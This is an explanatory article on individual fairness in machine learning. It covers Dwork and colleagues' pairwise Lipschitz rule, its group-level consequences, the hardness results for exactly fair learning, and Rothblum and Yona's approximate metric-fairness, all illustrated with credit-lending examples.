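# Group-level relaxations of individual fairness and the distance estimates they need from an auditor

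## The 2012 rule that similar people be treated similarly

Individual fairness requires automated decisions to treat two people similarly if they are similar for the purpose of the decision. The other broad approach to fairness in machine learning, group fairness, compares statistics such as acceptance rates between men and women, or between racial groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave the individual requirement its precise form. The paper circulated in November 2011 and came out in 2012, which is the year the literature gives for the rule. The rule is hard to satisfy because it covers every pair of people, and it requires a number for how different the two people in each pair are. Later researchers have tried to loosen both demands, mostly by replacing single pairs with averages over many.

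### Scores and group averages

A predictor is a function that takes what an institution knows about a person (income, debts, payment history) and returns a number. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, describes the standard kind of score as the expected outcome given the available information. For a lender, this is the share of applicants with the same record who repay. The lender then usually picks a threshold. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes by de Raaij (2026), gives the American FICO credit score as an example. FICO scores run from 300 to 850, and lenders commonly offer prime-rate loans to applicants who score 620 or more. A score of 620 corresponds to a default rate of 18%.

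The simplest test of group fairness for such a system is statistical parity, which requires the same acceptance rate, or the same average score, in each group. If a lender satisfies it, knowing that someone got a loan doesn't help you guess which group they belong to. A lender also can't get round the test by using postcodes as a stand-in for race.

But an average can be right even when individuals are treated very unfairly. de Raaij gives an example with two groups of four, each with two qualified and two unqualified members. The algorithm accepts the two qualified people in one group and the two unqualified people in the other. Both acceptance rates are 50%, so parity holds. Dwork and colleagues describe how an employer could do this through ignorance. Suppose that in a minority culture the most talented students go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while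 in the majority it is the other way round. An employer who looks for finance graduates in both groups will hire the less talented members of the minority, possibly at a rate that satisfies parity. Parity also does not prevent a firm from deliberately hiring unqualified members of a group and later using their poor record as a reason to stop hiring from it.

The ignorant employer does not know that a minority student in engineering resembles a majority student in finance. Such knowledge is the "awareness" of the paper's title, as Cynthia Dwork explained in Quanta Magazine's *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair* (2016). The paper expresses it mathematically as a distance between people.

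### The pairwise rule

Write f(x) for the score of person x, and d(x,x') for how different x and x' are for the task at hand. The rule is

|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ d(x,x') for every pair of people x and x'.

The gap between two people's scores may be at most their distance. The notation follows *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, 2018), where scores run from −1 to 1 and distances therefore from 0 to 2. Kim and colleagues also let the gap exceed the distance by a small slack, which is zero in the 2012 rule. The original version is more general, because Dwork and colleagues consider a procedure that gives each person a probability for each possible outcome, and they bound the difference between two people's probabilities. With only two outcomes, converting the probability p of acceptance to the score 2p − 1 and doubling the distances gives the formula above.

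A lender scores three loan applicants. Ada and Ben have nearly the same finances but live in different parts of town, while Cleo has missed several payments. The lender gives Ada a score of 0.6, Ben 0.3 and Cleo 0.1.

| Pair | Distance | Score gap | Within the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Ben | 0.1 | 0.3 | No |
| Ben and Cleo | 0.5 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Ada and Cleo | 0.6 | 0.5 | Yes |

The lender can fix this by raising Ben's score to 0.5, which leaves gaps of 0.1 to Ada and 0.4 to Cleo. Lowering Ada's score to 0.4 also works. The rule only limits how far apart scores can be, so the lender could even give Cleo the same score as Ada.

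A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The rule is called a "Lipschitz condition" because it sets this limit on the decision procedure, with a multiple of 1 and the distance d measuring the change in input. It forbids sudden jumps. A bank that accepts everyone at 620 and refuses everyone at 619 creates the largest possible gap between two almost identical applicants. Dwork and colleagues avoid such jumps by letting the procedure decide at random, with chances that change gradually from one person to the next. The rule therefore protects a person's chances, so two similar applicants with a 50% chance each may still get different answers.

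A predictor that gives everyone the same score satisfies the rule whatever the distances are, because every gap between scores is zero. It would also be more or less useless, as de Raaij remarks, because it ignores everything the lender knows. Fleisher (2021) objects in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that a college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, yet the capable ones can rightly complain of unfairness. This objection seems decisive against the rule as a full definition of fairness, but it is weaker against the rule as a constraint. Dwork herself told Quanta Magazine that similar treatment is "clearly not the entire story".

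The hard part is being both fair and accurate, which Dwork and colleagues state as an optimisation problem. A loss function assigns a loss to each outcome for each person, such as a bank's loss from refusing somebody who would have repaid. The task is to find the predictor with the lowest average loss among those that satisfy the rule. With the standard way of comparing probabilities, this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. This formulation assumes that somebody has already specified the distance d.

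### Who supplies the distance

Dwork and colleagues wanted someone other than the company making the decisions to choose the distance. They imagined that a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and that it would be public and open to continual revision. Ideally it expresses the truth about who is similar to whom, or failing that, the best approximation that society can agree on. Formally, they require only that distances are never negative, that they are the same in both directions, and that everyone is at distance zero from themselves.

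"Fairness Through Awareness" describes justifying the availability of the distance as "one of the most challenging aspects of our framework". Some measures already exist, such as credit scores and the formulas that some colleges use to combine grades with test results. According to the paper, machine learning should also help with distances between members of the same group, but comparisons across groups might need human insight. One of the paper's suggestions is to ask a panel of experts for the distances between selected pairs. Experts are costly, so the number of questions matters, and the paper leaves open how few would be enough to reconstruct all the distances approximately.

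Five years later, Dwork was no more hopeful about defining the distance. An admissions officer may see two very different applications from students who would be equally welcome, and the distance has to express how similar those students are as a number. Dwork told Quanta Magazine that this was "a much harder problem" than her earlier work on privacy, and she doubted that people can agree on who should be treated alike. The problem is also circular, because the right distance would have to come from a system that is already fair, and there may not be one. This point came up in a later lecture, reported in Northeastern University's *Harvard professor tackles algorithms, prediction, and fairness in lecture at Northeastern*.

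Fleisher's worked example shows how much moral judgement goes into the distance d. Two college applicants have similar grades and test scores and come from the same school, but one has a richer family. The distance between them is 0.01. An algorithm trained on past admissions gives them chances of 0.9 and 0.7, which clearly violates the rule. The distance is so small only because somebody decided beforehand that family wealth should not count.

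The problem is still open in 2026. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) calls it a recurring challenge that the principle is usable only once someone has specified a meaningful way to compare people. In *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) say that individual fairness has historically been rare in applied work because of this difficulty, and find that it is still underrepresented in real deployments.

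### From pairs to groups

The rule limits how differently two groups can fare on average, even though it doesn't mention groups. The limit is the Earthmover distance between them. This distance treats each group as a pile of earth spread over its members, with the same amount of earth in both piles. The work of moving earth from one person to another is the amount moved times the distance between the two people, and the Earthmover distance is the least total work needed to turn one pile into the other. For two groups of equal size, it is the average distance between partners when the members are paired across groups to make that average as small as possible.

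Under the rule, the scores of two partners differ by at most their distance, so the average scores of the two groups differ by at most the average distance between partners, which is the Earthmover distance. Dwork and colleagues also prove that some predictor that obeys the rule produces a gap this large, provided that distances never exceed the width of the score scale and obey the triangle inequality (a detour through a third person is never shorter than the direct route). The pairwise rule therefore guarantees statistical parity, up to a small error, exactly when the Earthmover distance is small. Groups that are far apart can still have equal average scores, as they do under a constant predictor, but the rule doesn't guarantee it.

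The paper's example of distant groups is an advertising campaign for loans. Suppose that in a population of 1,000, 100 people belong to a protected group S and the other 900 to T. The distance splits everyone into a low-credit cluster and a high-credit cluster, with people in the same cluster practically identical and people in different clusters as far apart as possible. The low-credit cluster holds 90 members of S and 90 of T, and the high-credit cluster holds the other 10 members of S and 810 of T. If the lender shows its better offer only to the high-credit cluster, 10% of S and 90% of T see it. Similar people are treated the same, but the gap between the groups is 80 percentage points.

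Suppose a regulator also requires statistical parity. Everyone within a cluster must have the same chance of seeing the better offer, and with these numbers the two groups' averages can be equal only if both clusters have the same chance too, which again leaves only the constant predictor. Without parity, a hostile lender could replace the plainer offer with an insulting one that drives away 90% of S and only 10% of T, without violating the pairwise rule.

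Dwork and colleagues' solution, "fair affirmative action", requires parity, keeps the pairwise rule within S and within T, and relaxes it between them. The procedure first assigns each member of S a lottery over several counterparts in T. The lotteries must together cover T evenly, similar members of S must get similar lotteries, and the average distance between people and their counterparts should be as small as possible. The procedure then finds the best predictor for T that obeys the pairwise rule, using a loss function that also counts the members of S matched to each person in T. Finally, each member of S gets the treatment of their counterparts. Dwork compared the idea to Texas's practice of guaranteeing the top students of every high school a place at a state university, even where the schools are segregated.

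The rule can now fail between the groups, but only by a limited amount on average. The worst violation against anybody in T, averaged over the members of S, is at most the average distance between people and their counterparts. Besides the case for preferential treatment, Dwork and colleagues give a more practical reason for relaxing the rule only between the groups, which is that information about distances between groups may be less reliable than information about distances within them.

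The conflict with parity extends beyond this example. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) proves that the predictor that achieves statistical parity with the lowest squared error is incompatible with a Lipschitz condition.

### Expectation, samples and unbiased answers

An average over a population is called an expectation, written E[·], and weights each possible value by its probability. If someone draws one of the three pairs in the table above, each with equal probability, the expected distance is (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.6)/3 = 0.4.

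No one can examine every pair in a real population, since even 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs. But if pairs are drawn independently at random, the sample average approaches the expectation as the sample grows.

People supply the distances for the sampled pairs, so those distances may be wrong. We write Δ(x,x') for a panel's answer when asked how far apart x and x' are. The answer is an unbiased estimate if E[Δ(x,x')] = d(x,x'), that is, if the errors cancel over repeated answers about the same pair. For example, suppose the true distance between Ada and Ben is 0.1, and the panel's three members would answer 0, 0 and 0.3. If a member picked at random replies, the estimate is unbiased even though each member's answer is wrong. A panel that answers 0.3 every time is consistent but biased, and asking it again doesn't help. "Unbiased" here refers to average error, not prejudice, though a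 panel that regularly exaggerates the distance between Black and white applicants would be biased in both senses.

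## Why the exact pairwise rule is hard to satisfy

The exact rule is hard to satisfy for four separate reasons. Even a panel that never makes a mistake can judge only a small share of the pairs in a real population. A predictor can be fair to everyone in its training data and unfair to people outside it. Finding a predictor that is both fair and accurate can take too long to be practical. Small errors in the distances can add up to large changes in people's scores. These difficulties depend on different assumptions, so avoiding one usually doesn't help with the others.

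### Pairs that nobody has judged

A population of 10,000 people forms 49,995,000 pairs. At thirty seconds a pair, one person would need more than 200 years of full-time work to judge them all. A panel that judged 100,000 pairs would cover 0.2% of them.

If the distance can be any function, those answers imply nothing about the other 99.8%. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo have their original scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the panel has judged Ada's distance to each of the other two but not the distance between Ben and Cleo. The panel's answers are consistent with a distance of 0.5 between Ben and Cleo, which would make their score gap of 0.2 fair, and with a distance of 0.1, which would make it unfair.

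Without a judgement, a pair is certain to satisfy the rule only if the two people's scores differ by no more than the slack. Suppose there is no slack, the lender chooses which 100,000 pairs the panel judges, and every answer is in the lender's favour. The lender still needs an answer for every pair with unequal scores. If ten people have one score and the other 9,990 have another, there are 99,900 such pairs, and moving an eleventh person into the smaller group takes the number past 100,000. So beyond a constant predictor, the panel could at best certify one that gives ten people one score and everyone else another.

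Drawing the pairs at random can't make it certain that the rule holds either. If exactly one pair in the population violates the rule, a random sample of 100,000 pairs misses it 99.8% of the time. If 1,000 pairs do, the sample still misses all of them about 13.5% of the time. A random sample can estimate how common violations are, but the exact rule allows none. Kim and colleagues state that no approach based on sampling can guarantee the exact rule.

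All of this assumes that the distance is arbitrary. Some structure, such as the triangle inequality, would help. Ada's distances to Ben and Cleo are 0.1 and 0.6, so under the triangle inequality Ben and Cleo must be at least 0.5 apart, and the lender can be sure about that pair without asking the auditor. But the inequality doesn't help with two people who are equally far from Ada, because it allows the distance between them to be zero.

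Kim and colleagues avoid the stronger assumption that the distance is a simple formula in the data the lender holds, because whoever designs the distance may know things the lender doesn't. For example, a regulator might take account of race or disability where the law forbids the lender to record them. Two applicants with identical files could then be at very different distances from a third. The distance would look arbitrarily complicated to the lender, even if the regulator's formula were simple.

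### People missing from the training data

Suppose now that the lender can look up the correct distance between any two people. It trains a predictor on 1,000 applicants, checks every pair among them and finds no violation, but the predictor may still be unfair to the next person who applies.

Dwork and colleagues assumed that the people in the data are the whole population. They remarked that with only a subsample there is "the additional challenge" of extending the predictor to everybody else. Rothblum and Yona (2018) started from that challenge in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*. A property generalises if a predictor that has it on a large enough training sample will almost always have it in the population from which the sample came. Exact fairness does not generalise. In their example, a very small group has no members in the training data, so a predictor can discriminate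 against this group and still be perfectly fair on every pair in the sample.

Suppose one applicant in 1,000 has a credit history from abroad. A random sample of 1,000 applicants has a 37% chance of including nobody from this group, and in that case a predictor that gives everyone in the group the lowest possible score passes every check. A sample of 10,000 reduces the chance of missing the group to below 0.005%, but it can still miss smaller groups, and has a 37% chance of missing one a tenth the size.

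The exact rule fails if even one pair violates it, whereas accuracy is an average. Being wrong about one applicant in 1,000 hardly changes a predictor's overall error rate, so good accuracy on the sample is decent evidence of good accuracy in the population.

The difficulty disappears under some conditions. Rothblum and Yona study linear predictors, among others. A linear predictor's score is a weighted sum of a person's features, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If each person is a point in a ball of radius 1, two people's scores differ by at most half the geometric distance between their points. So if the fairness distance between two people is never less than half that geometric distance, every such predictor obeys the exact rule for everyone, including people outside the sample.

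But that condition excludes exactly the cases for which Dwork and colleagues wanted a separate distance, such as a minority engineering student who resembles a majority finance student despite having a very different record.

### Hidden counterparts

A lender who can compute every distance could check fairness across all conceivable applicants instead of relying on a sample. Rothblum and Yona describe an algorithm that lists every possible predictor, discards each one that treats any pair unfairly, and keeps the most accurate of the rest. This takes a long time because 30 yes-or-no features produce about 1.07 billion possible applicants and some 576 quadrillion pairs, and each further feature doubles the number of applicants.

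Rothblum and Yona prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can be exactly fair for every possible distance and still find accurate predictors wherever fair ones exist. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size (here, the number of features), and computer scientists usually count only such algorithms as practical.

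In the simpler of the two versions, a person is a list of n features, each either +1 or −1, and all lists are equally common. The label, the outcome to predict, is the first feature. Without a fairness rule the problem is trivial, since a predictor that reads off the first feature is always right. Scores run from 0 to 1 and give the probability that the label is +1, so a distance of 1 between two people permits any gap between their scores.

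The construction uses two kinds of distance. Under the unrestrictive distance, any two different people are at distance 1, so every predictor is fair, including the perfect one. Under the counterpart distance, each person is at distance 0 from a hidden counterpart with the opposite label and at distance 1 from everyone else. An exactly fair predictor must give both counterparts the same score p. Its error is 1 − p on the one labeled +1 and p on the other, so the two errors sum to 1 for any p. Since the whole population consists of such pairs, the average error is exactly 1/2, the same as tossing a coin.

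The next step is to make it impossible for a fast algorithm to find out which kind of distance it has received. For this Rothblum and Yona use a pseudorandom generator, a function G that turns a short random string of zeros and ones into a longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from coin tosses. Here G turns n − 1 digits into 2n. Both kinds of distance follow one recipe, which contains a string y of 2n digits:

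1. If two different people have the same label, their distance is 1.
2. If their labels differ, go through the other n − 1 features and write 0 where the two people agree and 1 where they differ.
3. Apply G to this pattern. If the result is y, the distance is 0, and otherwise it is 1.

Suppose someone picks a pattern s at random and sets y = G(s). Then everyone has a counterpart, found by flipping the label and every feature that has a 1 in s. With four features and s = 101, the counterpart of (+1, +1, −1, +1) is (−1, −1, −1, −1). This procedure gives the counterpart distance.

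Suppose instead that somebody produces y by tossing a coin 2n times. There are 2^(2n) possible strings, and G can output at most 2^(n−1) of them, so the chance that y is among its outputs is at most 1 in 2^(n+1). Almost certainly no pattern leads to y, in which case all the distances are 1 and the recipe gives the unrestrictive distance.

The algorithm receives y and a full description of G, so it can compute the distance between any two people it picks, which is a large advantage over a lender who has to ask a panel. But to determine whether counterparts exist, it would have to find a pattern that G maps to y, and with 101 features there are about 10^30 patterns to try.

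A polynomial-time algorithm that is always exactly fair has an error of 1/2 with the counterpart distance, as the couples showed. Suppose that with the unrestrictive distance it found predictors with an error of 10%. Then anyone could use it to test whether a given string y came from the generator or from coin tosses. They would build the distance from y, run the algorithm, and measure the predictor's error on a few thousand random people. An error near 10% would mean that y came from coin tosses, and an error near 50% that it came from the generator. By the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no such fast test exists. So the algorithm's error must also be close to 1/2 with the unrestrictive distance, even though a perfectly fair and perfectly accurate predictor is available. The algorithm can confirm that this predictor is fair on every pair it checks, but it has no quick way to rule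 out counterparts among the pairs it hasn't checked.

Algorithms that are only sometimes fair face a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. For example, one that finds better-than-chance predictors 30% of the time with the unrestrictive distance breaks the exact rule almost 30% of the time with the counterpart distance.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) defines these as functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, meaning no efficient algorithm can recover an input from a random output noticeably more often than brute force would. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. *Quantum One-Way Functions and Related Cryptographic Primitives* (2026) describes one-way functions as the minimal assumption behind much of modern cryptography.

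Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. That question was still open in December 2026, when Lance Fortnow reviewed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that exactly fair learning would be tractable if P = NP. This seems a small reservation, since much of today's encryption would also fail in that case.

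The more serious limitation is the choice of distance. Rothblum and Yona concede that their distances are "arguably contrived", and no regulator would use a cryptographic function to decide which people are similar. They add that the distances obey the triangle inequality, so assuming it, which settled the case of Ben and Cleo, does not avoid the result here. They rule out an exactly fair algorithm that works for every distance, but leave open whether some natural class of distances escapes the result.

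The construction also shows that the difficulty depends on the pairwise rule covering every pair. Under the counterpart distance, the predictor that outputs each person's label treats everyone differently from someone at distance zero. But the probability that two people drawn at random are counterparts is 1 in 2^n, which is less than one in a billion for 30 features. This predictor would therefore satisfy a rule that allows a small share of unfair pairs. Rothblum and Yona give a polynomial-time algorithm for the task under such a relaxed rule, which they call approximate metric-fairness.

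Exact guarantees are sometimes possible for more ordinary similarity rules. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that if the rule is an explicit formula, a given predictor can be checked by searching for a pair of similar people with different outcomes. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) reports proofs that no such pair exists anywhere in the input space, for neural networks in their initial state and on all the datasets it used. In the same paper, ordinary training led to violations for more than 74% of instances in a law-school dataset. These proofs don't conflict with Rothblum and Yona's theorem, because the theorem concerns algorithms that must handle any distance.

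### Errors that add up along a chain

Even with a distance for every pair and a fast algorithm, a lender still needs the distances to be right. In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) works out how much harm small errors in them can do. The paper considers n people with scores between 0 and 1, and a list of pairs with an allowed gap for each. Under the 2012 rule, the allowed gap is the distance. The correction is the smallest amount c such that every listed pair can comply without anyone's score moving by more than c. For example, if two people have scores of 0 and 0.4 and may differ by only 0.1, the correction is 0.15, which moves their scores to 0.15 and 0.25.

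Listed pairs also constrain people who don't form a listed pair themselves. If Ada and Ben may differ by 0.1, and Ben and Cleo by 0.1, then Ada and Cleo can't differ by more than 0.2. In general, two people's scores can differ by at most the sum of the allowed gaps along any chain of pairs that links them, and the chain with the smallest sum is the one that counts. Write ρ(x,x') for this smallest sum, or 1 if the sum is larger than 1 or no chain exists. Shah shows that the correction is

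½ · max over all x and x' of ( |f(x) − f(x')| − ρ(x,x') ),

or zero if no pair exceeds its limit. The factor of one half is there because both people can move towards each other.

Now let each allowed gap be wrong by up to η, while the list of pairs stays the same. The most direct chain through n people has at most n − 1 links, so the limit on its two ends can be wrong by up to (n − 1)η, and the correction by half of that. Shah's bound on the change in the correction is therefore (n − 1)η/2. The change can't be greater than 1/2 in any case, since giving everybody a score of 1/2 satisfies every allowed gap and moves nobody further than that. (On the scale from −1 to 1 the cap would be 1.)

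With n = 101 and η = 0.01, the bound is 100 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.5, which is the cap. Shah gives an evenly spaced chain in which this actually happens. The 101 people have scores of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and the true allowed gap between neighbours is 0.01. The scores comply exactly as they are. If the auditor understates every allowed gap, the correction grows quickly:

| Reported gap between neighbours | Limit on the two ends | Correction |
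|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.008 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the last row, every answer is off by only one hundredth, yet the lender has to give all 101 people the same score. This would be true even if the auditor also reported, correctly, that the first and last person may differ by 1. The exact rule has to hold on every listed pair, so allowing a large difference between the two ends doesn't loosen the limits on the pairs in between.

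This worst case requires all the errors to be in the same direction. If each answer in the chain were independently 0.01 too high or 0.01 too low with equal chance, the errors would largely cancel, and the correction would typically be about 0.06. A consistent bias is therefore much more harmful here than noise of the same size, although under the exact rule even noise forces some scores to change.

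The effect of an error also depends on which pairs are listed. If the 101 people form 50 separate pairs with one person left over, there are no chains, and an error of 0.01 changes the correction by at most 0.005. Shah shows more generally that when all the listed pairs share one uncertain allowed gap, the effect of a small error depends on the number of links in the chain that currently determines the correction. That number may be far smaller than n − 1.

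A long chain also restricts its two ends only if the allowed gaps are tiny, because they must add up to less than 1. If every true and reported gap is at least 0.1, a chain that restricts its ends has at most nine links, and errors of 0.01 change the correction by at most 0.045, however many people there are. The danger is greatest when an auditor requires very small gaps along a long series of people, each only slightly different from the next, as may well happen with credit applicants ranked by income.

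Many systems use a yes-or-no version of similarity, in which a pair counts as similar if its distance is below some cutoff, and the rule limits the score gap only for similar pairs. A tiny error in the distance can then exempt a pair from the rule altogether. In Shah's example, two people have scores of 0 and 1, and the cutoff is a distance of 1. Say the allowed gap for similar people is 0.1. At a distance of 0.999, the two count as similar, and each score has to move by 0.45. At 1.001 they don't, and neither score has to move. A more precise auditor narrows the range of distances in which this can happen, but the difference in required score changes stays just as large.

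According to *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026), most research tries to improve the distance but leaves the cutoff under-specified or dependent on the method, and this is a main reason why evaluations of the same kind of fairness give different results. The 2012 rule has no cutoff, so an error of 0.002 in the distance between two people changes the correction they need by at most 0.001.

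## Approximate metric-fairness tolerates a small share of unfair pairs

In March 2018, Guy Rothblum and his co-authors released two different relaxations of the exact rule. In one, Kim and colleagues compare averages over sets of pairs. The other is the approximate metric-fairness of Rothblum and Yona, which keeps the condition on single pairs but lets it fail for a small share of them:

Pr[ |f(x) − f(x')| > d(x,x') + τ ] ≤ α.

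Here x and x' are two people drawn independently at random from the population, and τ is the slack. Scores and distances both run from 0 to 1 in this version. A pair is unfair if the gap between their scores exceeds the distance between them by more than τ, and α is the largest share of random pairs that may be unfair. With τ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, two people at distance 0.1 may have scores up to 0.15 apart, and at most one random pair in 100 may exceed its limit. Setting τ and α to zero gives the exact rule. The size of a violation doesn't matter, so two identical people with scores of 0 and 1 count the same as a pair just over the limit.

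### What a tolerance of 1% allows

The rule no longer guarantees anything to a particular person, but it limits how many people can be treated unfairly relative to a large share of the population. Each person has some share of the population relative to whom the lender treats them unfairly. The average of these shares is the probability that a random pair is unfair, which is at most 1%. If 10% of people had a share above 10%, they alone would push the average above 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so fewer than 10% of people can have a share that large. More generally, by Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with average a can exceed t in at most a fraction a/t of cases. Similarly, fewer than 2% of people can be treated unfairly relative to more than half of the population.

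Small groups can fare much worse. Suppose 1,000 applicants are equally creditworthy, and the lender gives five of them (0.5%) a score of 0 and the other 995 a score of 1, the largest possible gap. This produces only 5 × 995 = 4,975 unfair pairs out of 499,500, or just under 1%, so the lender complies. If six applicants received a 0, the share would be about 1.2%, and the lender would break the rule.

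For a larger group, the 1% limit leaves room for fewer unfair pairs per member. If a group makes up a share p of the population, a random pair consists of one member and one outsider with probability 2p(1 − p). At most α of all pairs can be unfair, so at most α/(2p(1 − p)) of these mixed pairs can be. For α = 0.01 this gives:

| Group's share of the population | Largest possible share of unfair pairs between members and outsiders |
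|---|---|
| 0.5% | 100% |
| 1% | 50.5% |
| 5% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 3.1% |

The calculation depends only on the group's size, so nobody has to name the group before training. A critic could even pick out the 10% of people whom the finished predictor treats worst, and the same limit would apply. Most rules for protecting many groups need a list of groups fixed in advance. For this reason, Kim and colleagues describe approximate metric-fairness as stricter than their own rule. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, say that it protects all subgroups larger than α. This overstates the protection, since a group only slightly larger than 1% can still face unfair treatment relative to half of all outsiders. Rothblum and Yona promise protection only to groups "significantly larger" than α.

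Even that guarantee is weaker than it sounds if similar people are rare. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, and all 100 are exactly as creditworthy as the best 45 of the other 900. The remaining 855 are at distance 1 from all 145 of them. The lender gives the 45 a score of 0.9 and everybody else, including the whole minority, a score of 0.2. Each member of the minority is now treated unfairly relative to each of the 45, which makes 100 × 45 = 4,500 unfair pairs, or 0.9% of the total, so the lender complies again. The rule counts unfair pairs as a share of all pairs, and the people in most pairs here are so far apart that no scores could make the pair unfair.

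### Why a sample is now good evidence

If the sample misses a group, the possible damage is limited under the relaxed rule but not under the exact one. One applicant in 1,000 has a credit history from abroad, so about 0.2% of random pairs include such an applicant. Even the worst treatment of this group can therefore add at most about 0.2 percentage points to the share of unfair pairs.

Checking a finished predictor is therefore fairly easy. A lender can draw 598 new applicants, split them into 299 pairs and look up the distance for each pair. If the predictor is unfair on at least 1% of all pairs, the chance that all 299 pairs pass is below 5%.

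Rothblum and Yona put each person in only one pair, which makes each pair an independent draw from the population of pairs. A sample of 1,001 applicants then gives 500 pairs, with one person left over. If pairs could overlap, the same sample would form 500,500 of them, but they would not be independent evidence, because a single applicant with a strange score would affect 1,000 pairs.

Training a fair predictor is harder than checking one, because the learner chooses its predictor after seeing the sample. If a predictor is unfair on 5% of all pairs, the chance that at most 1% of 500 sampled pairs are unfair is about one in a million. But a learner that searches through many millions of such predictors may well find one that passes by luck. The guarantee has to hold for every predictor in the class at once, so the sample size it needs depends on how flexible the class is. The paper measures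 flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how closely the best-fitting predictor in the class can match random labels of +1 or −1 given to the people in the sample, averaged over many labelings. For the classes in question, it shrinks as r/√m, where m is the sample size and r is a constant for the class.

If many pairs are right at their limits, two predictors with almost identical scores can have very different counts of unfair pairs. Rothblum and Yona therefore smooth the count over a small width σ. A pair counts as 0 if its score gap is at most d(x,x') + τ, as 1 if the gap is at least d(x,x') + τ + σ, and as a fraction in between. With τ and σ both 0.05, a pair whose gap exceeds its distance by 0.075 counts as one half.

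The smoothed count generalises because it changes gradually with the scores. It is never higher than the ordinary count with slack τ, and never lower than the ordinary count with slack τ + σ. So if few pairs in the sample are unfair with slack τ, few pairs in the population are unfair with slack τ + σ. The theorem gives a sufficient sample size of

m = O( r² · ln(1/δ) / (ε² · σ²) ),

where O(·) leaves out a constant factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class that is unfair on at most a share α of the sampled pairs is unfair on at most α + ε of the pairs in the population, once the slack rises from τ to τ + σ. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, and neither does the complexity of the distance. Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, restate the sample size as roughly 1/ε⁴ when the two errors are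 equal, which means that halving both errors takes 16 times as much data.

The bound's constants are very large. For linear predictors, the explicit version requires about 33 billion applicants when ε = 0.01, σ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, and still about 330 million when ε is raised to 0.05 and σ to 0.1. Worst-case bounds like this one are usually very pessimistic, so a lender would do better to train on the data it has and then check the result on fresh pairs.

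The formula may still help to compare groups. Balashankar and Lees (2019), in *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, fitted a separate logistic regression to each of four groups in a census dataset and used the fitted models to rank the groups by how much data they need. Black men needed the most data, but the dataset contains only 2,616 of them, compared with 19,174 white men, who ranked third. This ranking seems a rough guide at best, because it depends on the size of the weights in each fitted model. Applying the theorem to one group at a time also covers only pairs within that group, while complaints of discrimination usually compare people from different groups.

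### Learning an accurate linear predictor

Rothblum and Yona call their goal probably approximately correct and fair (PACF) learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a predictor that is approximately metric-fair in the population and almost as accurate as the best in a specified set of fair competitors. They treat fairness as a fixed requirement, such as one set by a regulator, so the learner can't trade it for accuracy. In the strong version, the competitors are all predictors in the class that satisfy the rule with nearly the same α and τ. Exhaustive search meets this goal but takes exponential time.

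A faster method is hard to find because the set of permitted predictors isn't convex, so a mixture of two permitted predictors may not be permitted. Suppose the sample has two pairs, one of which is allowed to be unfair, and there is no slack. Predictor A exceeds the limit by 0.2 on the first pair and just meets it on the second, while predictor B does the reverse. Both are permitted, but averaging their scores can give a predictor that exceeds the limit by 0.1 on both pairs, which isn't permitted. Without convexity, a learner may have to test different choices of which pairs to exempt, and there are about 255 billion ways to choose five pairs out of 500.

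The solution is to limit the total size of the violations instead of their number. The excess of a pair is max(0, |f(x) − f(x')| − d(x,x')), the amount by which the gap between its predictions exceeds its distance. In the example, A and B each have a total excess of 0.2, and so does their average. The total excess of a weighted average of two predictors is never more than the same weighted average of their total excesses. For linear predictors, minimizing error on the sample with a limit on total excess is therefore a convex problem, which standard methods solve in polynomial time.

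An average budget of α × τ per pair guarantees the original rule on the sample, because if more than a share α of the pairs had an excess above τ, the average excess would be above ατ. With α = 0.01 and τ = 0.05, the budget is 0.0005 per pair, or 0.25 in total for 500 pairs. Five pairs with an excess of 0.05 each use it up, as does one pair with an excess of 0.25. The algorithm sets the budget slightly lower to allow for sampling error.

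Limiting the average excess weakens the accuracy guarantee. A predictor that is exactly fair on 99% of pairs and has an excess of 0.5 on the other 1% obeys the rule, but its average excess of 0.005 is ten times the budget, so the algorithm can't choose it, however accurate it is. Rothblum and Yona therefore prove only a relaxed version of PACF learning. As the sample grows, the learned predictor becomes at least as accurate as any linear predictor that satisfies the rule with a slack τ' and a share α' = ατ − τ'. With the numbers above, τ' could be 0.0002 and α' 0.0003, so the predictors in this comparison are almost exactly fair. They always include every exactly fair linear predictor, since such a predictor has no excess on any sample. This is a real achievement given the hardness of exactly fair learning, but the learner benefits little from being allowed to treat 1% of pairs very unfairly.

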